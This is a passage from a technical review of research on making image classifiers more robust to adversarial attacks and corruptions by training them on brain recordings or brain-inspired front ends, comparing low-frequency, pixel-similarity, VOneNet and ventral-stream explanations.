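| 8 | 6% |
| 16 | Less than 0.01% |

The standard deviation of independent pixel noise falls to about 19% of its original value, because the random errors of neighbouring pixels largely cancel. A photograph's coarse shapes remain, so the network receives a much cleaner image.

The researchers also trained a network on images compressed to the 512 patterns that account for the most variation across the training photographs. In natural photographs such patterns are mostly coarse, so this compression is another way to remove fine detail.

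They compared these two networks with six ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, seven trained to resist attacks and two trained to resist corruptions. Every robust network relied more on low frequencies than the ordinary ones did. Networks that could only be fooled by coarser attacks also tended to require larger ones. This agrees with what Kong and colleagues found inside adversarially trained networks, though the hybrid test measures the whole network's behaviour, whereas Kong and colleagues used Gabor patches to measure individual units.

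Li and colleagues conclude that blurring makes a network as robust as this group of networks. The group is mixed, so this doesn't imply that blurring matches the best adversarial training under attack. But the blurred network did become more robust to both attacks and corruptions, which shows that removing fine detail can be enough to provide some robustness to each.

The researchers varied the blur's σ from 1 to 3 pixels and found that too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images, because it removed information the classifier needed. Most of the other CIFAR-10 networks lay close to the resulting curve of corruption accuracy against reversal frequency. The exceptions were the networks trained specifically on corruptions, so frequency was not the whole explanation even here.

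The comparison left out the mouse-trained network because it used grayscale images and the others used colour. The most useful comparison would be between that network and a blurred grayscale network with the same reversal frequency. If the two were equally robust, the frequency shift would be enough to explain the benefit of the neural data, but if the mouse-trained network did better, the V1 data would have contributed something else. Both networks are easy to train, so it's a little surprising that this experiment is missing.

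The explanation also works less well on larger photographs. On ImageNet, the researchers tested an ordinary network, two adversarially trained networks and six trained to handle corruptions. The corruption-trained networks again had lower reversal frequencies and higher accuracy on corrupted images. The adversarially trained networks also had lower reversal frequencies, but were less accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images, probably because their accuracy on clean images was poor. Networks also fell further from the blur curve than on CIFAR-10. However, the blurred ImageNet networks started from an already trained ResNet-50, so they may have kept some of its original biases.

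Blurring can change which features a network uses without improving its accuracy on distorted images. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images given to OpenCLIP, a large network trained on pictures and captions. With a σ of 2.5 pixels, the share of its decisions that followed an object's shape when shape and texture conflicted rose from 60% to 96%, the same as for people. But its accuracy on a collection of distorted and stylised images fell from 78% to 72%. The network had not been trained with the blur, so it had not adapted to the missing detail. The result suggests that a classifier has to be trained with a blur to benefit from it, as the one in the 2023 study was.

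### The spectral control

Safarani and colleagues had already used reconstructions from the conv-3-1 layer of their macaque-trained network to test whether the network was simply filtering out high frequencies. These reconstructions had suppressed background noise and emphasised edges.

For each reconstruction, the researchers made a comparison image they call a spectral control. They gave each wave in the original noisy photograph the strength it has in the reconstruction, without changing its position. If the reconstruction kept a coarse wave at 90% of its original strength and a fine one at 20%, the control does too. The control therefore has the same frequency content and total contrast as the reconstruction.

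If the network only strengthened some frequencies and weakened others, the control and the reconstruction should look the same, but the control had more background noise and weaker edges. Noise and edges can share a frequency, and a filter that weakens that frequency weakens both. To keep an edge while suppressing noise at the same frequency, a network has to use how waves of different frequencies line up at the edge. The macaque-trained network apparently does this.

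The control reproduced part of the effect. In the saliency analysis, it came closer than the baseline or the Oracle to matching the macaque-trained network's emphasis on salient regions, though that network's emphasis was still stronger in most cases. Safarani and colleagues therefore accept that changed frequency sensitivity might play a role.

The control relies on comparing noise and edges by eye. It also shows only that the layer does more than filter, and the extra processing may not be what makes the network robust. An ordinary convolutional layer followed by a threshold also does more than filter, so running the same test on a blurred network would show how much mismatch to expect when researchers have added only a simple frequency preference.

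### Frequency reliance without matching robustness

A May 2026 paper by Zhenan Shao and colleagues, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, directly changed networks' reliance on spatial frequencies and compared the effect with that of neural training. The neural targets were human fMRI recordings from seven areas along the ventral stream: V1, V2, V4, ventral occipital cortex (VO), parahippocampal cortex (PHC), lateral occipital cortex (LO) and temporal-occipital cortex (TO). Each network learned from one area, with the target applied to the layer just before the class scores, much later than the layers matched to V1 in the mouse and macaque studies. All the networks were ResNet-18s that classified colour photographs from 50 ImageNet classes.

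The first results seem to support the low-frequency explanation. Shao and colleagues attacked the seven guided networks and three controls, and measured how the attacks' power was spread across frequencies. They then correlated the shift in each band, relative to an unguided baseline, with the gain in robustness:

| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
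| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

More robust networks relied more on the coarsest band and less on the finest one. But robustness correlated most strongly with reliance on a band well above the coarsest, which the researchers call the human channel because earlier research had identified it as the one people need to recognise objects. Blurring an image can leave part of this band intact, so earlier results attributed to low frequencies might have come from the human channel.

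To find out, they trained new networks on sets of photographs in which some images had usable structure in only one frequency band. In those images, they kept the strength of every wave but randomised the positions of waves outside the band, which scrambles shapes and textures at those frequencies. They altered 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and left the test images unchanged.

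Training networks to rely on the human channel made them easier to attack, and the stronger bias did more harm. Networks biased towards both the human channel and the coarsest band were also less robust than networks with no bias. Favouring low frequencies alone made networks about as robust as the baseline or slightly more so. When the researchers blurred or filtered the training images instead of scrambling them, none of the biased networks improved.

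The gains from low frequencies were also small relative to the shift in reliance towards them. When trained with the same recipe as the neurally guided networks, a network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as much as those networks but was no more robust than any of them, including the one guided by human V1. A network trained with a mixture of coarser and finer low-pass masks shifted up to four times as much, but was only as robust as the network guided by LO. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of the neural benefit, these larger shifts should have produced larger gains.

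Shao and colleagues therefore think that a change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. This is convincing for their own networks, but it doesn't overturn the result for mouse V1. Their guided networks changed frequency reliance only slightly, whereas training with the mouse target lowered the reversal frequency by almost a third. The shift could be incidental in their networks and still explain most of the gains in those trained with the mouse target.

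Their low-frequency training also differed from the blurring layer in two ways. First, the layer removes fine detail from every image, including attacked ones, so an attacker can hardly use that detail. Scrambling half the training images leaves all of it available at test time. Second, the blur in one training condition was narrower relative to the image, because it copied the earlier σ of 1.5 pixels but the images were 224 pixels wide instead of 32. This blur halves the strength of waves at 4 cycles per image on the small images, but at 28 on the large ones. An equivalent blur would need a σ of 10.5 pixels. The other low-frequency conditions removed much more detail, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on this condition.

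Shao and colleagues object that a blurring layer also changes the gradients used in training and white-box attacks, which makes its effect harder to interpret. The objection has some merit, but the layer is smooth and passes exact gradients back to the image, unlike defences that rely on broken gradients. A black-box attack on the blurred networks would help to settle the question.

### How much of V1 similarity is pixel similarity

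In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias and colleagues tested the other simple explanation, pixel similarity. They kept the similarity loss from the mouse study and changed only its target, replacing neural similarities with pixel similarities. For each pair of photographs, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of pixel values after subtracting the mean from each. Across pairs, these similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with those from the neural predictor of mouse V1.

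A correlation of 0.83 means that pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variance in the predicted V1 similarities. The predicted V1 similarities are also more spread out than the pixel similarities. Similarities computed from the neurons' actual responses might follow pixel similarity less closely than the predicted ones do.

Pixel similarity is closely related to low-frequency content. Comparing two images pixel by pixel is mathematically the same as comparing the waves that make them up, with stronger waves counting for more, and the strongest waves in natural photographs are at low frequencies. Wolff and colleagues use the standard approximation that power falls with the square of frequency. On a 32-pixel image, that would put about half of the variance in waves of up to 4 cycles, which are about one in twenty of all the waves. A pixel target therefore gives coarse layout a large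 weight without any neural data. This fits the 2023 frequency study, in which Li and colleagues found that a few components captured most of the structure of the mouse similarity matrix and responded to coarse patterns.

Pixel similarity does not fully explain the gains, because a plain pixel target did not work quite as well as the V1 target. Networks trained on the pixel target resisted Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack better than ordinary networks, but not FGSM attacks transferred from another network. The V1 target helped against all three. So either the remaining 31% of the variance contains something useful, or the wider spread of the V1 values makes them a more effective target.

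One could separate these possibilities by reassigning the values in the V1 matrix so that the pair of photographs with the most similar pixels gets the highest value, the next most similar pair gets the second highest, and so on. This target would have the same spread of values as the V1 matrix but no information from V1 about which pairs are alike. If training on it improved robustness to transferred FGSM attacks, the spread would be the likely reason.

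### Replacing the recordings with a threshold

Attias and colleagues found a simpler way to improve the pixel target. They replaced each similarity, s, with one of three values:

- 1 if s is above a threshold
- −1 if s is below minus the threshold
- 0 otherwise

Most of their experiments used a threshold of 0.8 and a weight, α, of 10. The loss contains arctanh, which is infinite at 1 and −1, so in practice the extreme targets are set slightly inside this range. The table uses 0.99 as an example. Its last column shows the penalty, before multiplying by α, for a network whose similarities equal those of the pixels.

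| Pixel similarity | Plain pixel target | Thresholded target | Penalty for copying the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 (0.99 in practice) | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The network must learn to represent the first pair almost identically. It must represent the second pair as unrelated, though the two images are moderately alike. The third pair is nearly unrelated already. The rule is deliberately crude, so a pair with a similarity of 0.81 gets a target of 1, while a pair with 0.79 gets 0.

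According to the researchers, the network learns to treat very similar photographs as small perturbations of one another. This could help with noise. If an image has a contrast of c, measured as the standard deviation of its pixels, and independent noise with a standard deviation of n is added, the expected similarity between the original and the noisy copy is about c/√(c² + n²). With a contrast of 0.25 and noise of 0.08, the similarity is 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.8. It would fall below the threshold only if the noise exceeded about three quarters of the contrast. So a network that extends the rule beyond its training photographs would represent an image and its noisy copy almost identically.

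That extension isn't guaranteed, because two similar photographs usually differ in smoother ways than a photograph and its noisy copy. But it gives the thresholded target a more direct way to produce noise resistance than the original neural target had. It may also explain why thresholding works better than plain pixel similarity, which trains the network to preserve the difference between two nearly identical photographs rather than ignore it.

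The thresholded target did about as well as the neural one on grayscale CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the two targets performed similarly under Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack. The thresholded target also improved robustness to transferred FGSM, which the plain pixel target had not done. Neither target helped against SimBA.

The frequency pattern was also similar. The attacks that fooled networks trained with thresholded targets contained relatively more low-frequency power than those that fooled ordinary networks. On the corruption benchmark, Attias and colleagues used the same three bands as the 2023 study and a severity of 4 out of 5. The networks trained with thresholded targets did better than ordinary ones, with the largest gains on high-frequency corruptions, though the researchers acknowledge that the method is less effective on some other corruptions. These results by band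 compare the thresholded target with no target, so they don't show whether a neural target would have given the same gain in each band.

The method needs little data. The main experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, as the mouse study had, but 100 photographs, which form only 4,950 pairs, already gave a worthwhile improvement. Other variations also worked without requiring another animal experiment, including taking the photographs from CIFAR-10 itself or from CIFAR-100, using colour images, and training ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100.

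The researchers tuned the settings to keep at least 90% of the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images while improving its accuracy on distorted ones. This criterion allows a noticeable loss of accuracy on clean images. But they used the same threshold and weight for every combination of CIFAR and ImageNet images they tried, so tuning to each test can't explain the results.

### Equal robustness from different mechanisms

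The results with the thresholded target show that mouse recordings are not necessary for the gains measured in these tests. Targets calculated from a hundred photographs are enough to make a small classifier this much more robust. The mouse target may still have worked differently, since two different changes to a network can raise its accuracy by the same amount.

Some evidence suggests that the thresholded target and the mouse data work through different mechanisms. The thresholded target describes mouse V1 poorly, because similarities in mouse V1 vary continuously. It also seems to act on an earlier part of the network. With ImageNet photographs, the weight on the first convolutional layer averaged 0.62 over seven runs, compared with 0.38 for the fifth. In the mouse study, the fifth layer usually had the largest weight, but the layer with the largest weight varied between runs, so this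 evidence is weak.

A better test would compare mistakes image by image. Wolff and colleagues do this for people and networks with a measure called error consistency. It measures how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two networks each classify half of a set of noisy images correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 50% of the images. If the actual figure is 80%, their error consistency is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If the score between neural and thresholded networks were close to the score between two neural networks trained from different starting points, that would suggest that the two kinds of network had learned much the same solution. Researchers could also use the hybrid-image test to compare their reversal frequencies directly.

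Coarse image structure is a good explanation for a large part of the benefit of training on mouse V1, and pixel-based training can replace the mouse recordings. The evidence is narrow, because the direct comparison between neural and pixel targets used only mouse data, 32-pixel grayscale images and black-box attacks. Pixel similarity may be a worse substitute for macaque recordings. Relative to the photograph, macaque V1 prefers patterns at least four times finer than mouse V1 does. Training on macaque data also shifted the classifier's frequency reliance much less, and the spectral control found an effect that filtering alone could not reproduce. Safarani and colleagues' neural predictor could supply a macaque similarity matrix for the same photographs, so the two targets could be compared without recording from more monkeys.

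## Comparison with other brain areas and with built-in V1 models

Training a network to match V1 responses gives it some mixture of V1's properties, and researchers then have to work out which of them helped. They can avoid this problem by using a hand-written model of V1 as the network's fixed first stage, because they know which properties they included and can remove them. Other groups still train networks to match neural responses, but use later visual areas, whose responses are more closely related to object recognition.

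### A fixed model of V1

Dapello, Marques and colleagues built networks of the first kind, called VOneNets, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. Their starting point was the correlation between matching V1 and resisting attacks, which was 0.85 across 30 ImageNet classifiers and 0.73 without the three adversarially trained ones. They then replaced the first layers of ordinary classifiers with a block that works in three steps:

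1. It applies Gabor filters in 512 channels. The filters' orientations, spatial frequencies and sizes are random draws from the distributions that earlier experiments found in primate V1.
2. Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which pass on a filter's positive outputs and set negative ones to zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart.
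3. It adds random noise to every output, with a variance equal to the output itself.

Complex cells respond to a pattern without registering its exact position. If the two filters give 0.6 and 0.8, their combined strength is √(0.6² + 0.8²), or 1. Sliding the stripes a little might change the outputs to 1 and 0, but the combined strength would still be 1.

The outputs are scaled to match real V1 neurons, which fire an average of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. With a variance equal to this mean, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is usually larger than the signal. The noise is present during both training and testing.

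The block never changes, while the rest of the network learns to classify full-size ImageNet photographs in the usual way. The method needs no neural responses to those photographs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet version of ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| The same without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
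| The same without high-frequency filters | 67.0% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Training on adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

The attack column covers PGD attacks under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, each at two strengths. The two L-infinity strengths are a quarter of a brightness step and one full step.

The V1 block added 34.7 points of accuracy under attack but only 1.2 points on corrupted images. By contrast, the best-supported gains from co-training on V1 are on noisy and corrupted images. The VOneNet came within about a point of adversarial training on these attacks, but the adversarially trained network was trained to withstand changes of up to four brightness steps, and the test used changes of at most one. Dapello, Marques and colleagues accept that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against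 the kind of attack it trains on. The V1 block also improved resistance to attacks in two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S.

### Most of the protection comes from noise

Without the noise, accuracy under attack drops to 20.5%, leaving only about 4 points of the 34.7-point gain, while clean accuracy and corruption accuracy both rise slightly. But adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the VOneNet's overall gain in robustness, averaged over attacks and corruptions.

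Noise at test time could make the network appear robust by masking its gradients. To guard against this, the researchers averaged ten gradient estimates at every PGD step and checked that large enough attacks reduced accuracy to zero. When they attacked the network with its noise switched off, it kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so training with noise had made the later layers more robust.

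The versions with and without noise explain V1 responses almost equally well, but the version with noise classifies 51% of attacked images correctly, compared with 20% for the version without it. This weakens the argument that resemblance to V1 produces robustness, because the usual measure of that resemblance does not capture the effect of noise, the property that mattered most here.

It also suggests that V1 co-training lacks noise in the network's own units. A network trained on a neural predictor's noise-free outputs never has to classify images using units as unreliable as real neurons. Training on noisy responses to single image presentations would not fix this, because it adds noise to the training targets rather than to the units.

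Removing the high-frequency filters from VOneNet improved its accuracy on corrupted images, mainly those with noise or blur, as the low-frequency explanation predicts. It also lowered accuracy under adversarial attack, roughly in proportion to the drop in clean accuracy.

### Whether the tuning has to match real V1

A front end could help simply because it contains Gabor filters, whatever their mix of sizes and frequencies. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared two VOneNets based on ResNet-18. The researchers sampled one model's filters from the biological distributions and the other's uniformly from the same ranges. They removed the noise from both and trained four networks of each type on Tiny ImageNet.

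| Front end | Clean | Mean of 15 corruptions | JPEG compression | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-18) | 57.7% | 22.1% | 31.7% | 9.7% |
| Evenly spread filters | 55.7% | 21.8% | 32.6% | 8.5% |
| Biological filters | 56.6% | 23.9% | 36.8% | 9.3% |

The biological version of the front end beat the evenly spread version on all 15 corruptions. On average, the evenly spread version did no better than having no front end, so the whole benefit depended on the mix of filters. The two versions differ by 2.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative drop of 8.72%.

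In the earlier ImageNet study, which kept the noise, switching to evenly spread filters lowered accuracy on corrupted images by only 1.1 points and caused no measurable drop under attack. Barbulescu and colleagues did not test attacks. The evidence that V1's exact tuning matters is therefore limited to corruptions, and the effect is small.

They argue that the biological version isn't just a low-pass filter, since both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the biological one is slightly better on clean images. But the number of filters doesn't show how strongly each one responds. In the biological version, but not the other, the average response falls as the preferred frequency rises. The filters with the most influence on later layers also prefer somewhat lower frequencies in the biological version. A bias towards low frequencies could therefore still account for part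 of the difference.

V1 may not be the best early stage to copy. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, modelled the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to V1. Their block adjusts each part of the image for local brightness, then applies filters that subtract the signal around each point from the signal at that point. One of its four channels also evens out local contrast. They tested this block alone, a V1 block alone, and the two in sequence.

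| Front end | Gain on corruptions, ResNet-18 | Gain on corruptions, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and relay | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

These gains are relative, so 18.1% on a baseline of about 22%, like the one in the previous table, would be about 4 percentage points. The retinal block did better than the V1 block with both networks, and much better with VGG-16. It mostly corrects for brightness and contrast, which engineers could do without reference to the brain. With both blocks in place, clean accuracy fell by between 3% and 4% in relative terms. Piper and colleagues report no tests against adversarial attacks and leave neuronal noise to future work.

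### Seven areas of the human brain

If robustness builds up along the ventral stream, training a classifier to match later areas should make it more robust than training it to match V1. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, using fMRI recordings from the same seven areas that the group later used in its work on spatial frequency. The main results come from one person's responses to about 9,800 photographs, most of them shown three times.

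For each area, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 as a neural predictor. They then trained a second ResNet-18 to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet categories and to reproduce the predictor's outputs for the same images:

L = L_task + α × (squared error between the network's neural outputs and the predictor's)

The neural outputs branch off just before the class scores, so training on the neural target affects the whole network, whereas in the macaque co-training study it affected only the first five convolutional layers.

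Under a PGD attack, all seven guided networks kept more of their clean accuracy than the controls. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped about equally, and guidance from V4 helped more. The lateral occipital, ventral occipital and parahippocampal areas helped more still, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) helped most. The order was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, which none of the V1 studies used. It was also the same on CIFAR-100, with smaller gains, and in an image-captioning task. Recordings from three other people gave a similar hierarchy. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* shows the hierarchy again with five training runs per area.

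The results are relative to each network's clean accuracy, so they show the order of the networks more reliably than the size of the differences between them. For example, a network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40% under attack keeps half of it, while one that falls from 60% to 33% keeps 55% and looks more robust, even though it classifies fewer attacked images correctly.

The macaque study did not rule out that any second task based on the images would protect a network. In one control, a network learned to reproduce the outputs of an untrained predictor with random weights, which depend on the image but contain no information from the brain. This gave no protection, which makes that explanation less likely, although a random network's outputs may differ too little between images to be a demanding task.

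The shuffled controls are weaker. At each training step, they paired the image with the predictor's response to a different, randomly chosen image. Because there is no fixed pairing to memorise, the network does best by predicting the average response, which requires hardly any change to its features.

The researchers also compared the guided networks with ones trained using an ordinary regulariser, a comparison the studies of clean accuracy lacked. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also makes the loss smoother around each image. At the same smoothness, the guided networks better resisted attacks designed for an unguided network. But their features were also less like the unguided network's, and attacks transfer less well between dissimilar networks. Attacking both kinds of network directly at matched smoothness would be a fairer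 test.

There are at least three reasons to doubt that the order reflects each area's level in the brain:

- **Signal quality.** TO had the most reliable fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues say they can't tell whether this explains its lead. TO is also a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study in connection with object recognition.
- **The matched layer.** All seven targets applied to the end of the network, which suits a late area better than V1. When Federer and colleagues applied a V1 target to a late layer, clean accuracy fell well below the baseline.
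- **Feedback.** fMRI is too slow to separate V1's first response from signals that return to it from later areas. Its V1 target may include some processing from higher up.

Matching each area at the layer that best predicts it, with equally noisy targets, would address the first two. Until someone does this, the hierarchy is good evidence that targets from later areas work better at the end of a network, but weaker evidence that V1 is a poor target for early layers.

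### Human EEG

EEG measures electrical activity through the scalp. It is cheaper and much faster than fMRI, but it can't locate activity precisely. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG recordings from ten people who viewed 16,540 photographs of objects in 1,654 categories. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify the photographs and to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over 100 time points. They balanced the classification loss and the squared error of the EEG predictions by the same method as in the macaque study.

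The researchers trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 designs for the part that predicts EEG, ten people and three starting points. They attacked the networks with PGD, using two measures of perturbation size, and with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change to the image. The gains in accuracy over an ordinary ResNet-50 were modest but consistent.

Networks that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61 depending on the attack. The correlation was strongest for brain activity about a tenth of a second after the image appeared. But the 720 networks share only 24 designs. Designs that used both of the last two blocks of ResNet-50 tended to do well at both EEG prediction and robustness, so some of the correlation could come from the design rather than the brain data.

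Shuffled and random EEG also improved robustness, as shuffled targets had in the mouse study, though the most robust network gained more from real EEG. Guo, Choksi and colleagues call for research into which statistics of neural activity produce these gains.

The EEG results slightly favour later visual areas. The networks best predicted signals from electrodes at the back of the head, over early visual cortex, but robustness correlated more strongly with how well they predicted signals from electrodes slightly further forward. The researchers conclude that later processing contributes more to robustness. However, each electrode picks up activity from several areas, so this evidence is much less direct than the fMRI comparison.

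### Inferior temporal cortex as a target

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained networks to match recordings from macaque IT, at the far end of the ventral stream from V1. Their objective uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that the mouse study's loss resembles:

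CKA = Σ K_ij M_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ M_ij²)

K_ij is the dot product of the network's features for images i and j, after subtracting the average, and M_ij is the same quantity for the neurons' responses. CKA is 1 when K and M are proportional. It compares all image pairs together, whereas the mouse study's objective scores one pair at a time, and it gives more weight to images with stronger responses. The code released under the title *Aligning Model and Primate Late Stage Visual Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023) applies a logarithmic form of this loss to CORnet-S and validates the result on a second set of recordings.

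The trained networks resisted white-box attacks better, and their mistakes became more like people's. Dapello, Kar and colleagues conclude that closer alignment with the primate brain leads to more robust behaviour, and they call for larger neural datasets. The effect on mistakes matters because there is no obvious reason why matching V1 would produce it. But the study doesn't show that IT is a better training target than V1, since the V1 studies used other objectives, networks and images.

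It is also unclear whether, in networks never trained on neural data, robustness goes with similarity to IT as it does with similarity to V1. The answer seems to depend on the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with macaque V4 and IT, using a measure that compares the signals each system provides for deciding between categories. The robust networks were no closer to the brain than ordinary networks were, though they had become much less like the ordinary networks. But in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) screened networks as possible models of IT, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored best on all three criteria, including CKA.

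### Sensitive neurons in a robust visual system

Guo, Lee and colleagues wanted a model of IT so that they could attack a monkey's neurons. The case for neural teachers assumes that the brain's responses barely change when an image changes slightly, and they tested this directly. For each recording site, they measured

sensitivity = average over images of the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ, with the L2 size of δ at most ε

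Here r is the site's response, x is a photograph and δ is the change to it. Dividing by σ, the spread of the site's responses to ordinary photographs, makes the result comparable with that for artificial units.

The experiment ran for six days. Each day the researchers used the model to design image changes for 21 sites, showed the altered images to the monkey, and refitted the model to the responses. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

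The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of adversarially trained networks. The true gap with the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model while those on the networks used exact gradients.

The changes were small. An ε of 1 is a smaller change than turning one pixel from black to white, and people asked whether an image had been changed this much were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, an ε of 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a photograph from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. At an ε of 10, the sites responded to the altered photographs at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories.

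The researchers call it an apparent paradox that such sensitive neurons underlie such robust vision. They suggest that primate vision may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects the errors when it combines many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox, because a system can be robust without having robust parts. If a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons, an attack that shifts only one of them shifts the average by a hundredth as much. They are right that the experiment provides little evidence about what the monkey saw, since the animal only had to keep its gaze still. But an attacker could also target the average itself, which the experiment did not test.

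The result suggests a limit to what a neural objective can gain by matching individual sites. A network whose units copied IT sites perfectly, including their responses to altered images, would be far less sensitive to those alterations than an ordinary network. Its individual units would still be no more robust than those of an adversarially trained network. To gain more, it would have to learn how the population as a whole stays reliable. Objectives that compare whole populations, such as similarity matching and CKA, suit this better than response prediction. However, they need large recordings, because a small sample of neurons may miss much of a population code, as Lonnqvist and colleagues warn. The experiment covered only IT, so V1 could behave differently.

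By the last day of the same experiment, Guo, Lee and colleagues had about 100,000 samples for fitting their model, including responses to images altered specifically to disturb the neurons. The co-training studies lack such data because their targets come from clean photographs. A neural objective built on these data could directly teach a network which small image changes affect the brain's responses and which do not.
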